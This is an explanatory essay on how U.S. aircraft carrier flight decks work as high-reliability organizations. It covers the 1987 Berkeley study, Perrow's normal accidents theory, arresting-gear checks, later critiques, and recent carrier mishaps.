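# Aircraft carrier flight decks as high-reliability organizations, and what AI labs can learn from them

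## The 1987 study and the question behind it

An aircraft carrier is a warship that serves as an airfield. Its crew launch aircraft from the flight deck by catapult and recover them by arrested landing, or trap, in which a hook under the tail catches a cable that stops the aircraft. In 1987 three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, asked why American carriers had so few serious accidents in flight operations, although their crews were young and constantly changing. Their article helped to found the study of high-reliability organizations (HROs), which run hazardous, complex technology at high capacity, must avoid serious failures, and seldom have them. Hospitals and oil companies later borrowed ideas from that research. Writers on AI safety now cite it when they ask how the companies that build advanced AI could do dangerous work safely.

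*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) quotes a senior air officer who compared working on a carrier to running San Francisco Airport with only one short runway and a single gate. In this version of the airport, planes must take off and land at the same time, at half the usual interval, while the runway rolls. Crews fuel them with the engines running, among live bombs and rockets, on a surface slick with oil and salt water. The radar is off so that an enemy cannot find the ship. The crew members are about twenty years old, and half of them have never been near an aircraft before.

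The officer was partly joking, but the details are accurate. A typical deployment of six to eight months involves eight to ten thousand arrested landings. Before each one, sailors adjust the cables' braking machinery to the weight of the incoming aircraft. If the setting is too heavy, the cable can pull the hook out; if it is too light, the aircraft can roll off the end of the deck into the sea. Roberts told Luce (2019), in *The Opposite of Complacent*, that carrier pilots speed up to land, whereas airline pilots slow down. The aircraft needs that speed to take off again if the hook misses every cable. Parking is also hard. One of the three researchers tried arranging aircraft on the scale model that the deck's controllers use, and jammed the deck so thoroughly that a real crew would have had to push an aircraft overboard to clear it.

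The people also don't stay long enough to master all this. A carrier replaces half its officers each year and nearly its whole crew about every forty months. About every eighteen months it more or less starts again with a workup, the months of training at sea in which the crew and the squadrons become one team before deployment.

### Normal accidents

The puzzle grew out of *Normal Accidents* (1984), in which the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have catastrophic accidents however well people run them. He developed the theory from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania (Roberto, 2008, *Why Catastrophic Organizational Failures Happen*). A relief valve stuck open, an indicator in the control room suggested that it had closed, and the operators, misreading the state of the reactor, cut back its cooling water. None of these faults was dramatic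 by itself, but together they caused part of the core to melt.

In Perrow's account, such accidents need two conditions at once. The first is complexity, which means that parts of the system interact in ways its designers did not foresee and its operators cannot see. The second is tight coupling, which means that one step follows another so fast or so rigidly that a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its staff have time to sort out problems. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so engineers can work out most of its failures in advance. A nuclear reactor is both complex and tightly coupled, so its operators face failures they did not foresee and have no time to sort them out.

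Perrow also doubted that better management could solve the problem. Complexity requires people on the spot to use their own judgement, while tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses because nobody has time to deliberate. Perrow thought an organization could not do both. Extra safety devices might not solve the problem either, since each one adds parts that may interact with the rest of the system.

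A normal accident is one that people should expect from the design of a complex, tightly coupled system, whoever runs it, even if such accidents are infrequent. Rochlin and colleagues accepted at the outset that experience supported Perrow's theory, and they listed four disasters that met its criteria: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and the chemical releases at Seveso in Italy and Bhopal in India. Perrow defined the category more narrowly and refused to count either Bhopal or Chernobyl, as Bourrier (2011) notes in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*. This matters for carriers because if normal accidents are rare even among disasters, a ship can go many years without one and still be the kind of system that Perrow described.

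Carriers were an awkward case for the theory. A flight deck seems to meet both of Perrow's conditions. Rochlin and colleagues doubted that anyone in the Navy knew every task involved in flying from a ship, and events on deck move too fast for anyone to refer a decision up the chain of command. Yet the ships performed well without the long training, careful selection and stable teams that electrical utilities and air traffic control centres rely on. Air traffic controllers also seldom change jobs, and they keep aircraft far apart by fixed rules such as five-mile spacing. The Navy rotates its people constantly and loads as many aircraft as it can, because a ship with a roomier deck would have less fighting power. If reliability depended on stability and wide margins, carriers should have been the least reliable of the three.

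Scholars later disputed how far this contradicts Perrow. In a 1993 book on nuclear weapons safety, the political scientist Scott Sagan presented Perrow's work and the Berkeley research as competing theories, the first pessimistic and the second optimistic. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) likewise present the Berkeley research as the optimistic reply. La Porte objected in 1994 that the research followed on from Perrow's and did not compete with it, but Perrow disagreed in the same journal. The 1987 paper fits La Porte's reading better than Sagan's, because it accepts Perrow's general theory and examines apparent exceptions.

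### The Berkeley project

The three authors came from different disciplines. Gene Rochlin earned a doctorate in physics in 1966 and retrained in political science in the mid-1970s, according to the biographical page *Gene I. Rochlin*. Todd La Porte, a professor of political science, had served in the Marine Corps as an infantry officer and then an attack pilot. Karlene Roberts, an organizational psychologist, taught in Berkeley's business school. Paul Schulman, a scholar of public administration at Mills College, and Karl Weick, an organizational theorist then at the University of Texas, also worked with the group. Roberts (2003), in *HRO Has Prominent History*, dates the project's start to 1984, but Bourrier puts it two or three years after Perrow's book, which would make it 1986 or 1987.

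Most research on disasters at the time started from a failure and worked backwards. The Berkeley group wanted to watch organizations that might have failed and had not. The 1987 article names three: carriers, air traffic control, and the management of the electricity grid at Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility. *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, a chapter Roberts wrote some thirty years into the field's history, names carriers, air traffic control and the same utility's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Bourrier reconciles the two lists by explaining that the group first studied the utility's grid and power generation departments and added Diablo Canyon later. For the carrier article, the 1987 list is the safer guide because it dates from when the work was going on.

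Roberts recalls that the research began with a one-day workshop aboard the carrier USS Carl Vinson, which people from the other two organizations also attended. Managers from all three felt they faced the same difficulties. This was some encouragement to treat a warship, a control centre and a power company as one class, though the researchers had already picked the organizations for their apparent success. Bourrier describes the choice as deliberate, since the group never meant to take a large sample and test which organizations qualified. Such a design can describe how a successful organization works, but it includes no unsuccessful one for comparison.

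Access to a warship at sea is hard to get, and La Porte's past probably helped. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* credits him with arranging the team's placements on two carriers. Rochlin and colleagues called the Navy community their "gracious host", and they published in the *Naval War College Review*, a journal that naval officers read. Their article does not name a funder or the office that approved the visits. They advised that safe flying depends on keeping experienced chief petty officers and on enough time at sea, which the Navy would have been glad to hear because both cost money.

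The team followed two ships, the Carl Vinson and the USS Enterprise. The researchers observed them under four captains in all, during training and workup off California and across the Pacific into the South China Sea. Roberts also watched the first sea trials of a new carrier, the USS Theodore Roosevelt. She described the fieldwork in a 1988 working paper that Bourrier quotes. Over three years, the researchers went to sea for five to ten days at a time and spread themselves around the ship so that no one person's impressions would dominate. While one worked on the deck, another might be on the bridge and a third in the tower from which officers direct launches and landings. They typed up their notes every few hours when the ship's pace allowed.

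The team had not planned to rely so heavily on observation. Rochlin later wrote that the study started with ordinary interviews and surveys and moved towards ethnography, the close observation of people at their work. Roberts explains that researchers need to know roughly what is going on before they can write a questionnaire, and the team had no earlier research on organizations like these to draw on. So they watched, and talked with naval personnel of every rank. In *How to Hunt a Very Reliable Organization* (2011), Rochlin judged the fieldwork as intimate as that of researchers who join the group they study, except that the work was too dangerous and complex for the team to take part. Bourrier admires the project but finds that its members never described their methods very fully.

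The researchers observed only flight operations. Roberts points out that a carrier's crew also navigates, handles weapons, manages supplies, and houses and feeds about six thousand people, and that the findings do not automatically cover any of this work. This limit mattered during the research period, when the Enterprise ran aground on Bishop Rock, off San Diego. Rochlin and colleagues thought that a demanding exercise, which combined parts of two usually separate exercises, might have contributed to the grounding.

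They titled the article's last section "Some Preliminary Conclusions" and wrote that their research was far from complete, especially in comparisons with other organizations. They also did not set out to advise anyone. "Making things work better was not the reason for our being there", Rochlin wrote in 1996. The article describes practices, such as the most junior sailor's right to halt flying, and offers reasons why they might work. It contains no general list of principles for other organizations. Twelve years later, Weick and two colleagues drew up the five HRO principles, now the best-known summary of the field.

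Rochlin and colleagues published the article in the journal's Autumn 1987 issue. Roberts (1990) then introduced the carriers to academic readers in *Some Characteristics of One Type of High Reliability Organization*, arguing that existing research on organizations did little to explain those that could do great physical harm to themselves and their surroundings. The *Naval War College Review* reprinted the 1987 article in 1998, with notes by the editors. Rochlin and colleagues had predicted that the Soviet Navy, which had no tradition of large carrier operations, would need several workups of two or three years each on its new nuclear carrier, and would probably lose lives, before it came near Western rates of flying. The editors noted that the Soviet Union began a nuclear carrier in 1988 but never completed it, though two conventionally powered carriers were fitting out when the article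 appeared. A second navy learning carrier operations from scratch would have given Rochlin and colleagues something close to the comparison they lacked.

### What counts as a high-reliability organization

Rochlin set out six criteria for the term in 1993, which Roberts reproduces. Most concern what other people demand of the organization. It must operate safely or reliably to keep its permission to operate, and it must also deliver a high level of service. It cannot easily trade a little safety for a little more capacity. It therefore avoids learning its main task by trial and error, for fear that "the first error will be the last trial". Its people must manage the technology actively, in real time, while keeping enough flexibility for events they can foresee only in outline. If either service or safety slips, outsiders will notice almost at once and judge the organization to have failed.

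A carrier shows why the demand for service belongs in the definition. Its captain could make the deck much safer by flying half as often, but would then be failing at the job. The Berkeley group did not mean to include organizations that stay safe by doing very little.

The criteria do not include an accident rate, however, and the disagreements over the definition start there. In the interview with Luce, Roberts gave the original definition as an organization that works in technically demanding conditions and prevents errors with catastrophic consequences. Her co-editor Rangaraj Ramanujam, who studies safety in hospitals, added a long record of avoiding such errors. By that standard an organization must qualify by its results, whereas much of Rochlin's list would fit any organization under severe enough demands, including one about to have a disaster. Rochlin recognized early that the label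 wrongly suggested the group had measured its organizations against a fixed, absolute standard, and he came to think "reliability-seeking" might have been a better term.

Wider use of the label has made the problem worse. Bourrier complains that people now apply it to any organization whose work puts the public or the environment at risk, although the original sense required that society tolerate no failure. She adds that the Berkeley group never counted NASA. In her view, later users turned the features that researchers had found in successful organizations into a checklist of excellence and forgot the demand for failure-free operation. Roberts concedes that the contributors to the volume she edited with Ramanujam do not share a definition, and regrets that "HRO" has become a marketing label.

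## How a flight deck keeps errors from becoming accidents

Rochlin and colleagues wrote their article before anyone had settled on a definition of a high-reliability organization, and most of it describes the crew's daily work. They attributed the carriers' reliability to four features: procedures that crews had worked out themselves, constant turnover, authority that shifts with the task, and redundancy. They argued that turnover and shifting authority help make a carrier reliable, though most managers would count both as faults.

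### Procedures that nobody designed

In 1946 the Navy's carrier crews were well practised at flying propeller aircraft from straight decks. Over the following years the Navy changed almost everything about the job. Angled decks, with a diagonal landing strip, replaced the straight ones, and crews had to relearn launching, landing and parking. Jets needed new routines for fuelling, maintenance and engine storage. Lights and lenses now showed pilots the correct path down, and controllers aboard used radar to direct the approach. Aircraft also grew heavier and faster. Crews had no book on how to fit any of this into their existing routines and could practise only at sea, so they worked it out there and wrote little of it down.

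Self-design, in the article's title, means that the people doing the work develop its procedures and pass them on, and no designer knows the whole operation. A chief on the flight deck told the researchers that on paper the job can't work, so you try it, and "after a while, you figure out how to do it right".

An attempt to install a computer system called ZOG on the Carl Vinson showed how scattered the resulting knowledge was. ZOG needed almost complete information about the ship's operations to run as intended, and Rochlin and colleagues thought this would be nearly impossible to collect without a large special effort.

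Rochlin later wrote that high-reliability organizations avoid learning their main task by trial and error. That seems to contradict this history, but in practice crews limit the harm a mistake can do. During a workup they spend many weeks handling single aircraft, and many more gradually adding aircraft, until they can launch and land them in quick succession. They treat safety as fixed and use the time to become faster and more efficient. They also have to repeat much of this on every ship, since no two carriers are quite alike. When one new carrier left the shipyard, its first crew could not arrange aircraft on the deck effectively, partly because the scale model in the control room stood at right angles to the real deck. The model also blocked the handling officer's view from his only window.

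The Navy's written rules and formal training don't explain how to make the whole ship run smoothly. Rochlin and colleagues called its standard flying procedures (NATOPS) and similar guidelines "the book of historical errors", because they forbid actions that have ended badly before and offer little guidance on the best way to do the work. Such prohibitions can keep newcomers away from known dangers but can't prepare anyone for new ones. Other manuals cover single tasks in great detail, and schools ashore teach the basics. One senior chief said that you have to know the written material, but that it "rarely helps when you really need it".

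Crews who learn from their predecessors may inherit steps that no longer have a purpose. In *Organizing for Reliability*, Roberts retells a story about an officer who inspected a gun drill and asked about a step that nobody could explain. A First World War veteran eventually recognized it as the step for holding the horses. Roberts thinks HROs probably keep obsolete steps too. Carrier crews tend to change a proven method only after some unit has demonstrated an improvement at sea, and in the 1980s the operators of sophisticated radars still logged their data with grease pencils. Rochlin and colleagues saw that neither the Navy nor an outside analyst could easily tell whether this reluctance to change was useful caution or just habit.

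### Why turnover might help

The Navy rotates its crews even though so much of the knowledge is in people's heads that losing them should be ruinous. It does this because long tours at sea are hard on people's lives ashore and because it prefers to train its officers as generalists, not to improve reliability. As a result of the generalist training, many who join a ship are also new to the job they will do there. Their tours don't match the ship's schedule, so a newcomer may replace an experienced officer in a critical post halfway through a deployment.

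Rochlin and colleagues acknowledged the drawbacks of constant turnover. They cited the military analyst Lewis Sorley, who called its effect "turbulence" and considered it the main reason that units lose cohesion. Carrier officers seldom stay in one job long enough to become experts. Most learn to recognize a situation and act without working through every step, but they don't acquire the intuition that comes from years of doing the same thing. An officer with a special talent for some task may never perform it at sea again. Individual improvements often disappear because their inventors leave before anyone else adopts them.

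Rochlin and colleagues argued that turnover nevertheless helps, because coping with it keeps the crew teaching and learning. Nearly everyone aboard is teaching someone. A typical lieutenant commander is trying to master his present job while training his juniors and learning about the job he will probably hold next. They described the ship as one gigantic school. They thought that stable, routine work makes people complacent, and that a carrier's crew is seldom settled enough for that to happen. Young officers bring new ideas and old chiefs defend the traditional way, so the crew keeps debating even standard procedures.

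Turnover also affects procedures. A method that works only when two particular people understand each other will fail when one of them leaves, so the methods that last are those a competent stranger can pick up. These also tend to be robust in an emergency. People who move between ships carry ideas with them, often as "sea stories" about something that went wrong or a trick that worked. The air bosuns, who specialize in launching and recovering aircraft, had recently formed an association whose members gave papers at annual meetings.

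This system depends on the chief petty officers, the senior enlisted specialists. Many spend long careers in one specialty, moving between similar ships, and build expertise that officers don't stay long enough to gain. A new officer outranks the chief but has to learn the details of the work from him, and must earn his respect to do so. Rochlin and colleagues counted this as a benefit of rotation in its own right. Many of the officers and some of the crew have also served on other carriers. Replacements arrive a few at a time, so except after a major refit, there are always people aboard who know the ship.

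The turnover figures therefore overstate how much knowledge is lost. Most people who leave a carrier's crew remain in the Navy, and some of them take what they know to another carrier. A company whose staff left for other industries at the same rate would have no such supply of experienced people.

It is harder to tell whether turnover does more good than harm. The researchers saw the constant teaching firsthand, but they had no carrier with a stable crew to compare. A stable crew that trained as hard might do even better. The researchers also urged the Navy to keep its experienced chiefs, so they evidently did not think rotation was good for everyone.

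### Rank and the authority to stop

Young officers on a carrier often outrank chiefs they depend on. The ship has a steep hierarchy and can enforce orders in ways no civilian employer can, and the researchers expected to find salutes and formal commands everywhere. They often did, but during flight operations people usually worked together as if they were colleagues of roughly equal standing.

A senior officer on an admiral's staff said that the ship's people lay several other patterns of organization, or authority overlays, over the formal one at different times, depending on the task. A man may belong to a squadron that evaluates him but take direction from someone else while working in aircraft maintenance. Many officers change roles several times during a day of flying. According to APSF (2003), a newsletter on patient safety in anaesthesia, a carrier's units also work slightly differently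 on a humanitarian mission, a search and rescue, or night training.

Planning the next day's flying shows how an overlay works when there is time to talk. The officers responsible for the mission, training, maintenance, weapons and aircraft handling want different things, and they argue it out in person and by phone. Each asks as much as possible of the other units and refuses demands that would endanger his own unit or wear it out. A superior gives a direct order only when the officers reach an impasse, which is rare. An officer who foresees trouble therefore has the chance and a motive to object before the plan is final.

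There is often no time for discussion on the flight deck, so everyone there has the authority to suspend flight operations. Even the most junior sailor may do so without asking first, and in the proper circumstances must. Superiors may review and criticize the decision afterwards, but they will not punish the sailor for being wrong, and they will often publicly congratulate a sailor who was right.

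The protection matters because a needless halt usually just delays aircraft waiting to land or take off, while an unreported hazard may lead to the loss of an aircraft and its crew. A sailor who feared punishment would want to be certain before acting, and by then it might be too late. The authority is also narrow. Rochlin and colleagues describe a power to suspend flying, which is much easier to entrust to a twenty-year-old than the power to direct it.

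Rochlin and colleagues thought that the military hierarchy made this informality possible, and called formal rank the "lubricant" of the informal arrangements. Rank changes only by regular procedures, so a lieutenant can lose an argument about tomorrow's schedule, or a commander can take a petty officer's advice, without losing standing. If they can't agree, everyone knows who will decide. In an organization where people's standing is always in question, they have more reason to treat a disagreement as a contest and to keep useful information to themselves.

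The researchers rarely saw anyone hoard information or undermine a colleague. Officers of the same rank compete for good ratings, but each benefits if the whole unit performs well. Interviewees generally said that abuse of the rating system was rare and that politics mattered little below the rank of captain. Most had done well under the system, however, so their opinion is weaker evidence than what the researchers saw themselves.

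The navigation bridge works under more formal and traditional rules than the flight deck, and Roberts thought something like the deck's stop authority would be useful on the bridge too.

### Spare capacity and trained stand-ins

The crew can sometimes respond to a problem by stopping work, but often they must carry on. They then need to be able to complete a task another way if the people or equipment responsible for it fail. Rochlin and colleagues called this ability operational redundancy.

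Some of a carrier's redundancy is technical, such as a second radar antenna or a backup computer. The ship also has supply redundancy, carrying extra aircraft and spare parts so it can go on fighting after breakdowns and losses. These extras crowd the deck, so redundancy that helps the mission can reduce the margin for safety.

The researchers were most interested in decision redundancy, which means that several people check a decision and others can take it over if those responsible fail. A ship has too few bunks and posts to provide replacements by duplicating whole departments, but there are two other ways. One is to give each unit less work than it could handle, so that it can take on the tasks of another unit that fails. Rochlin and colleagues saw this spare capacity on the bridge during a battle drill, when some of those on duty had to act as casualties. The other is to train people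 whose main job is elsewhere to step in when needed.

Spare capacity requires more people than the daily work needs. Trained stand-ins take up less room, but each must learn a second job and may leave the first one undone when called away. The Navy uses both but relies more on stand-ins. Rotation helps supply these stand-ins, because most officers and a fair proportion of the senior enlisted men know several jobs besides their own and could do them in an emergency.

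The Combat Direction Center, from which officers direct the ship in battle, depends on backups and supervision. Fairly junior officers make crucial decisions in this one vulnerable room, and no other room on the ship does the same work. But each of its tasks has a backup somewhere. If the center can no longer control the fighter aircraft, for example, the crew of a radar plane or of another ship in the group can take over. Even in calm periods, senior officers supervise the room and several other people are "just watching".

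Watching and listening also let the crew catch wrong decisions. While aircraft are landing, almost everyone involved is talking on one of several channels. The researchers at first heard this as meaningless chatter, but came to see that experienced people don't follow every word. Instead, they know how the routine should sound and react almost at once when something doesn't fit.

That takes some knowledge of other people's jobs. *Collective Mind in Organizations* (Weick and Roberts, 1993) builds a theory of the flight deck on this point. In this account, people understand that their own task is part of a connected system and fit what they do to what others are doing, which the paper calls "heedful interrelating". The theory helps explain why a dozen listeners can be more useful than a dozen people who each know only one job.

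But listeners help only if they speak up. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a fighter from its own carrier group in the Red Sea. According to U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), one contributing factor was a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. This is a Navy term for pressing a correction on a colleague who is about to make a mistake. The investigators also found that the cruiser had had too few opportunities to train with the rest of the group.

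### One landing

The arresting gear shows these checks at work in a simple task that the crew repeat constantly. On the ships that the Berkeley team studied, four cables lay across the landing area, each connected to its own engine below deck, which acts as a brake. As the aircraft pulls the cable out, the cable drives a piston that forces fluid through a valve. A heavier aircraft needs a smaller valve opening, so that the fluid resists more strongly. The aim is to stop every aircraft in about 340 feet, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Hook and Release*. The newest carrier, the USS Gerald R. Ford, uses a different system, described in NAVAIR's *AAG ready for props and jets*, so what follows applies to the older ships.

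An arresting-gear controller in the tower identifies the type of aircraft on approach and determines its weight setting. *Control Valve Weight Selector Indicator Circuit*, a page of a Navy training manual, says that the controller then telephones the setting to the engine rooms and afterward checks that every room has responded correctly. In each room a separate team sets its own engine, and an electrical link turns a dial in the tower to show the new setting. An operator at the edge of the deck has a matching set of dials. The landing signal officers, who stand beside the landing area and guide the pilot in, also repeat the settings. Up to a dozen people around the ship may be listening. On a busy day the teams make between six hundred and a thousand individual settings.

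The hook may catch any of the four cables, so the crew sets all four arresting engines. A wrong setting on any of them is dangerous because the others cannot compensate for it.

If one team mishears the number, one of the four dials in the tower will show a different setting from the other three, so the controller, the deck-edge operator or one of the listeners has a good chance of noticing before the aircraft lands. If nobody notices, the aircraft is in danger only if it catches that team's cable. The four teams work in separate compartments, so a mistake in one doesn't affect the others.

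A wrong call from the tower is much harder to catch. If the controller mistakes the aircraft for a heavier type, all four teams will set their engines to the same wrong number, so comparing the dials will reveal nothing. Whichever cable the hook catches, the brake will be too strong and may pull the hook out. Adding more teams would not help, because they would all get the number from the same person. Catching the mistake takes someone who knows independently which aircraft is coming, such as a landing signal officer who can see it. Rochlin and colleagues noted that only an error in the tower could make all four settings wrong together, and added that the tower had several other independent checks, which they did not describe.

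All these checks concern the weight setting, but the arresting gear can fail even when that setting is correct. In May 2025 the carrier USS Harry S. Truman lost a fighter when an arresting cable failed during a landing. The aircrew escaped with minor abrasions. Investigators traced the accident to poor maintenance, and the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* gives the root cause as the crew's failure to install the proper washer. With a part missing, a large connecting pin slid out of place over at least fifty landings before it broke, according to Fine Day Radio's *Takeaways from the Navy's investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign*.

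The people who inspect and maintain the gear are responsible for finding a loose pin. U.S. Fleet Forces Command named understaffing, limited knowledge and inadequate training among the contributing factors. The investigators also found that maintenance staff had struggled to fit their work around flight operations. The admiral in charge of the Truman's group called the loss "entirely preventable" and blamed people at every level of leadership for letting maintenance decline so far.

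## Whether these practices explain the safety record

The Berkeley researchers claimed that carriers were very reliable, and that practices such as cross-checking, constant teaching and the junior sailor's right to halt flying made them so. The evidence for one of these claims is much better than for the other. A ship might have few accidents for other reasons, such as better equipment or luck. The practices might also help a great deal on a ship that still loses aircraft.

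### How reliable the landings were

Rochlin and colleagues gave error figures for only one task, setting the arresting gear. In April 1987, while the researchers were aboard, the Enterprise recorded its 250,000th arrested landing. Its crews had set four engines for each landing, about a million settings in all, and the records showed no aircraft lost to a setting error. On the much newer Carl Vinson, nobody could recall a reportable incident of any kind in the first seventy thousand landings.

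A million settings without a loss is still consistent with a small error rate. Suppose each setting independently has the same chance, *p*, of being wrong and causing the loss of an aircraft. The chance of a million settings without a loss is then (1 − *p*)^1,000,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about three in a million. This is the 95% upper bound on the error rate, because at any higher rate a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time.

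But the settings aren't independent. All four settings for a landing start from the same call in the tower, and the same people and machinery carry over from one landing to the next. The hook also catches only one cable, so each landing tests only one of the four settings. It is safer to count landings instead. With no losses in 250,000 landings, the same arithmetic gives an upper bound of twelve per million, and even that assumes that errors on different landings are independent.

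The fleet-wide estimate relies on the memories of experienced air bosuns and chiefs, who thought that perhaps six or seven serious setting errors had occurred on all American carriers in twenty years. From this, Rochlin and colleagues estimated that there was about one uncorrected error with serious consequences per million settings, which they compared to the chance of a mid-air collision on a domestic airline flight. They didn't give the total number of settings, but their estimate implies six or seven million, or about 1.6 million landings. That is eight to ten deployments' worth of landings a year, which is believable for the American fleet.

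One error per million settings is about one serious error every 250,000 landings. At that rate, more than a third of ships would complete 250,000 landings without one. So the Enterprise's record fits the estimate for the fleet, but it doesn't show that its crew was better than other crews.

These figures also leave out most of the ways a flight deck can kill people. In January 1969 a rocket exploded on the Enterprise's deck, and the resulting explosions and fire killed 28 of her crew. Even the arresting gear has dangers besides a wrong weight setting. It caused three deaths and twelve major injuries between 1980 and early 2016, according to The War Zone's *This Has To Be One Of The Most Terrifying Carrier Landing Videos*, which cites the Virginian-Pilot newspaper.

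In March 2016 an arresting cable snapped on the USS Dwight D. Eisenhower as a radar plane landed, injuring eight sailors. The Aviationist's *Terrifying video shows an E-2C Hawkeye almost crashing into the sea* (2016) describes the plane dropping out of sight beyond the deck and reappearing several seconds later, still flying. AVweb's *Carrier Cable Break Creates Drama* reports that maintenance staff had rigged the gear wrongly and that the Navy acknowledged its manuals explained the procedure poorly. The same ship's arresting gear failed again on 28 September 2026 as a jet was landing. The aviators ejected, and the accident injured eight people in all. A week later, investigators were still looking for the cause, according to *USS Dwight D. Eisenhower returns to port after aircraft mishap* (Ceder, 2026).

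The biggest gap in the 1987 figures is the number of errors that somebody caught. Crews didn't have to report a wrong setting if they corrected it in time, so nobody knows how often it happened. Suppose the teams on one ship get one setting in a thousand wrong, and the people listening catch all but one in a thousand of those errors. One setting in a million is then still wrong when the aircraft lands. A ship whose teams get only one setting in a hundred thousand wrong, but whose listeners catch only nine out of ten errors, would have the same accident record. Rochlin and colleagues may have been right to credit the record to redundancy and to the crew's knowledge of each other's jobs, but the record by itself can't show that they were.

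The Navy was still short of such data decades later. In 2023 the office responsible for catapults and arresting gear began a project to make better use of safety information. It found that valuable information might be in an aircraft hazard report, another command's maintenance files or a sailor's memory, according to NAVAIR's *Safety Pilot Tackles Launching and Arresting Aircraft*.

### No unsuccessful carrier to compare

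Even a perfect count of errors wouldn't show what kept the number low. The Berkeley group picked its organizations because they seemed to succeed, and Roberts later acknowledged that most research in the field still "selects on the dependent variable", meaning that researchers choose cases by the outcome they want to explain. If every ship in the study has both constant teaching and a good record, the teaching may be the reason for the record, or it may be something that all carriers do. To tell the difference, the researchers would have needed a carrier with similar aircraft and missions but many more accidents. If the chiefs on that ship taught just as much, and its sailors were just as free to halt flight operations, that would be strong evidence against the idea that these practices explain the safety record.

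Better equipment may also explain the safety record. The angled deck lets a pilot who misses every cable fly off and try again, whereas on a straight deck the aircraft might have hit others parked ahead. The new landing lights and radar may have helped too. Roberts says the researchers knew little about how the ships had worked in the past. They therefore couldn't check whether accidents fell when the equipment improved or when the working practices developed.

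Roberts also worried that the team had studied parts of organizations in isolation. She called this a possible "error of the third kind", a precise answer to the wrong problem. A flight deck depends on shipyards, on the supply of trained sailors and on the admirals who decide how long a ship stays at sea, so a decision made ashore can cause trouble even for a crew that does everything well.

The 1987 article comes closest to a comparison when it describes such a decision. To save money, the Navy cut one carrier's workup by two weeks, and the ship had to finish training during a demanding mid-ocean exercise. The crew got through it, partly because the referees adapted how they evaluated the ship. But Rochlin and colleagues thought the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher, and the crew were openly unhappy with their performance. The researchers put their remark about the grounding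 of the Enterprise in a note to this passage, but they didn't say that it was the ship whose workup had been cut.

This is decent evidence that time at sea matters, but much weaker evidence for the other practices, because the crew presumably kept the same chiefs, rules about halting flights and habit of listening in.

The researchers also saw a weakness in the Navy. They called it a "can-do" organization, visibly reluctant to say "we're not ready" until the situation was already dangerous. Although a twenty-year-old on deck could stop a landing without asking anyone, a ship's officers found it hard to tell their superiors that the whole ship needed more time. An officer who says a carrier isn't ready upsets the plans of the people who will decide on his next promotion.

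### Sagan, Perrow and Leveson

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan examined the American military's control of nuclear weapons, which had an apparently excellent record because there had never been an accidental nuclear explosion. He searched its history for close calls and found many more dangerous incidents than the record suggested. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder, probably a bear, that was climbing the fence, and raised the alarm. The wrong alarm went off at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots there headed for the runway in fighters armed with nuclear weapons before an officer stopped them.

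The alarm was a safety device, and Sagan shared Perrow's worry that extra safeguards can cause accidents. He also doubted that organizations learn well from close calls, because people who fear blame have reasons to play them down or hide them. He concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the history better than the Berkeley group's more hopeful view. A similar search on carriers would reveal little about the arresting gear, because crews left no record of the settings they had corrected.

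In 1994 Perrow welcomed the book, which he thought strengthened his theory by showing how the interests of groups inside an organization get in the way of safety. La Porte and Rochlin replied that they had been describing how certain organizations worked under unusual demands, and had never promised that such organizations would be free of accidents. That is a fair account of the 1987 article, but it limits how much others can take from the research, because a hospital or company that copies a carrier's practices hopes to have fewer accidents.

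The argument is hard to settle because both sides can explain away contrary evidence. Someone who agrees with Perrow can say that any carrier with a clean record just hasn't had its accident yet. After the submarine USS Greeneville struck a Japanese fishing boat in 2001, Roberts, who takes the other side, wrote that the submarine's culture had gone from high to low reliability "in a matter of hours". If a crew can stop being an HRO that quickly, defenders of the theory can say this happened before any accident, so no accident can count as evidence against it.

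*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, by the engineer Nancy Leveson and colleagues, raises a more basic objection. It argues that research of this kind confuses reliability with safety. A thing is reliable if it does what it is supposed to do every time, and safe if it doesn't hurt anyone, so it can be one without the other. If the tower gives the engine teams a wrong number and they set it correctly, they have been reliable, but the landing is dangerous. A sailor who halts flying because of a suspected hazard makes the ship safer but less reliable at launching aircraft on time.

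The distinction matters when companies borrow the idea. Roberts reports that in 2001 the oil company BP used HRO ideas in a programme to improve refinery availability, the share of time its refineries were able to run. Four years later an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed fifteen people. Roberts doesn't say whether Texas City took part in the programme, so the explosion doesn't show that the ideas failed. But availability is a measure of reliability, and managers can raise it for a while by putting off shutdowns for repairs.

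In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) go further, arguing that the conclusions of HRO research are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. But they don't share Perrow's pessimism. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) notes that Leveson addresses the same kinds of accident as Perrow, but with more confidence.

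The Berkeley researchers can answer part of this. They wrote about safety and reliability together, as things a crew must balance against fighting power, and their account of the stop authority is about safety in Leveson's sense. But their numbers measure how rarely one task went badly wrong, which a reader can easily mistake for a measure of how safe the ship was.

### Four accidents on one deployment

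Several of these practices had decayed on the Truman during its 2024–25 deployment. The Gettysburg shot down one of the carrier's jets, another was lost when the cable failed, and a third fell out of the hangar. The carrier also collided with a merchant ship. The retired Navy commander Kirk Lippold said the normal number of aircraft lost was "0 to 1", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*.

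In the cable accident of May 2025, a damper on the fourth cable failed, according to U.S. Fleet Forces Command. The crew had several chances to prevent the accident. Task & Purpose reports that sailors had reassembled the gear wrongly that morning, and that a man assigned to check it probably never did the visual inspection that would have revealed the problem. Fatigue had led the crew to cut corners on maintenance and on checking each other's work.

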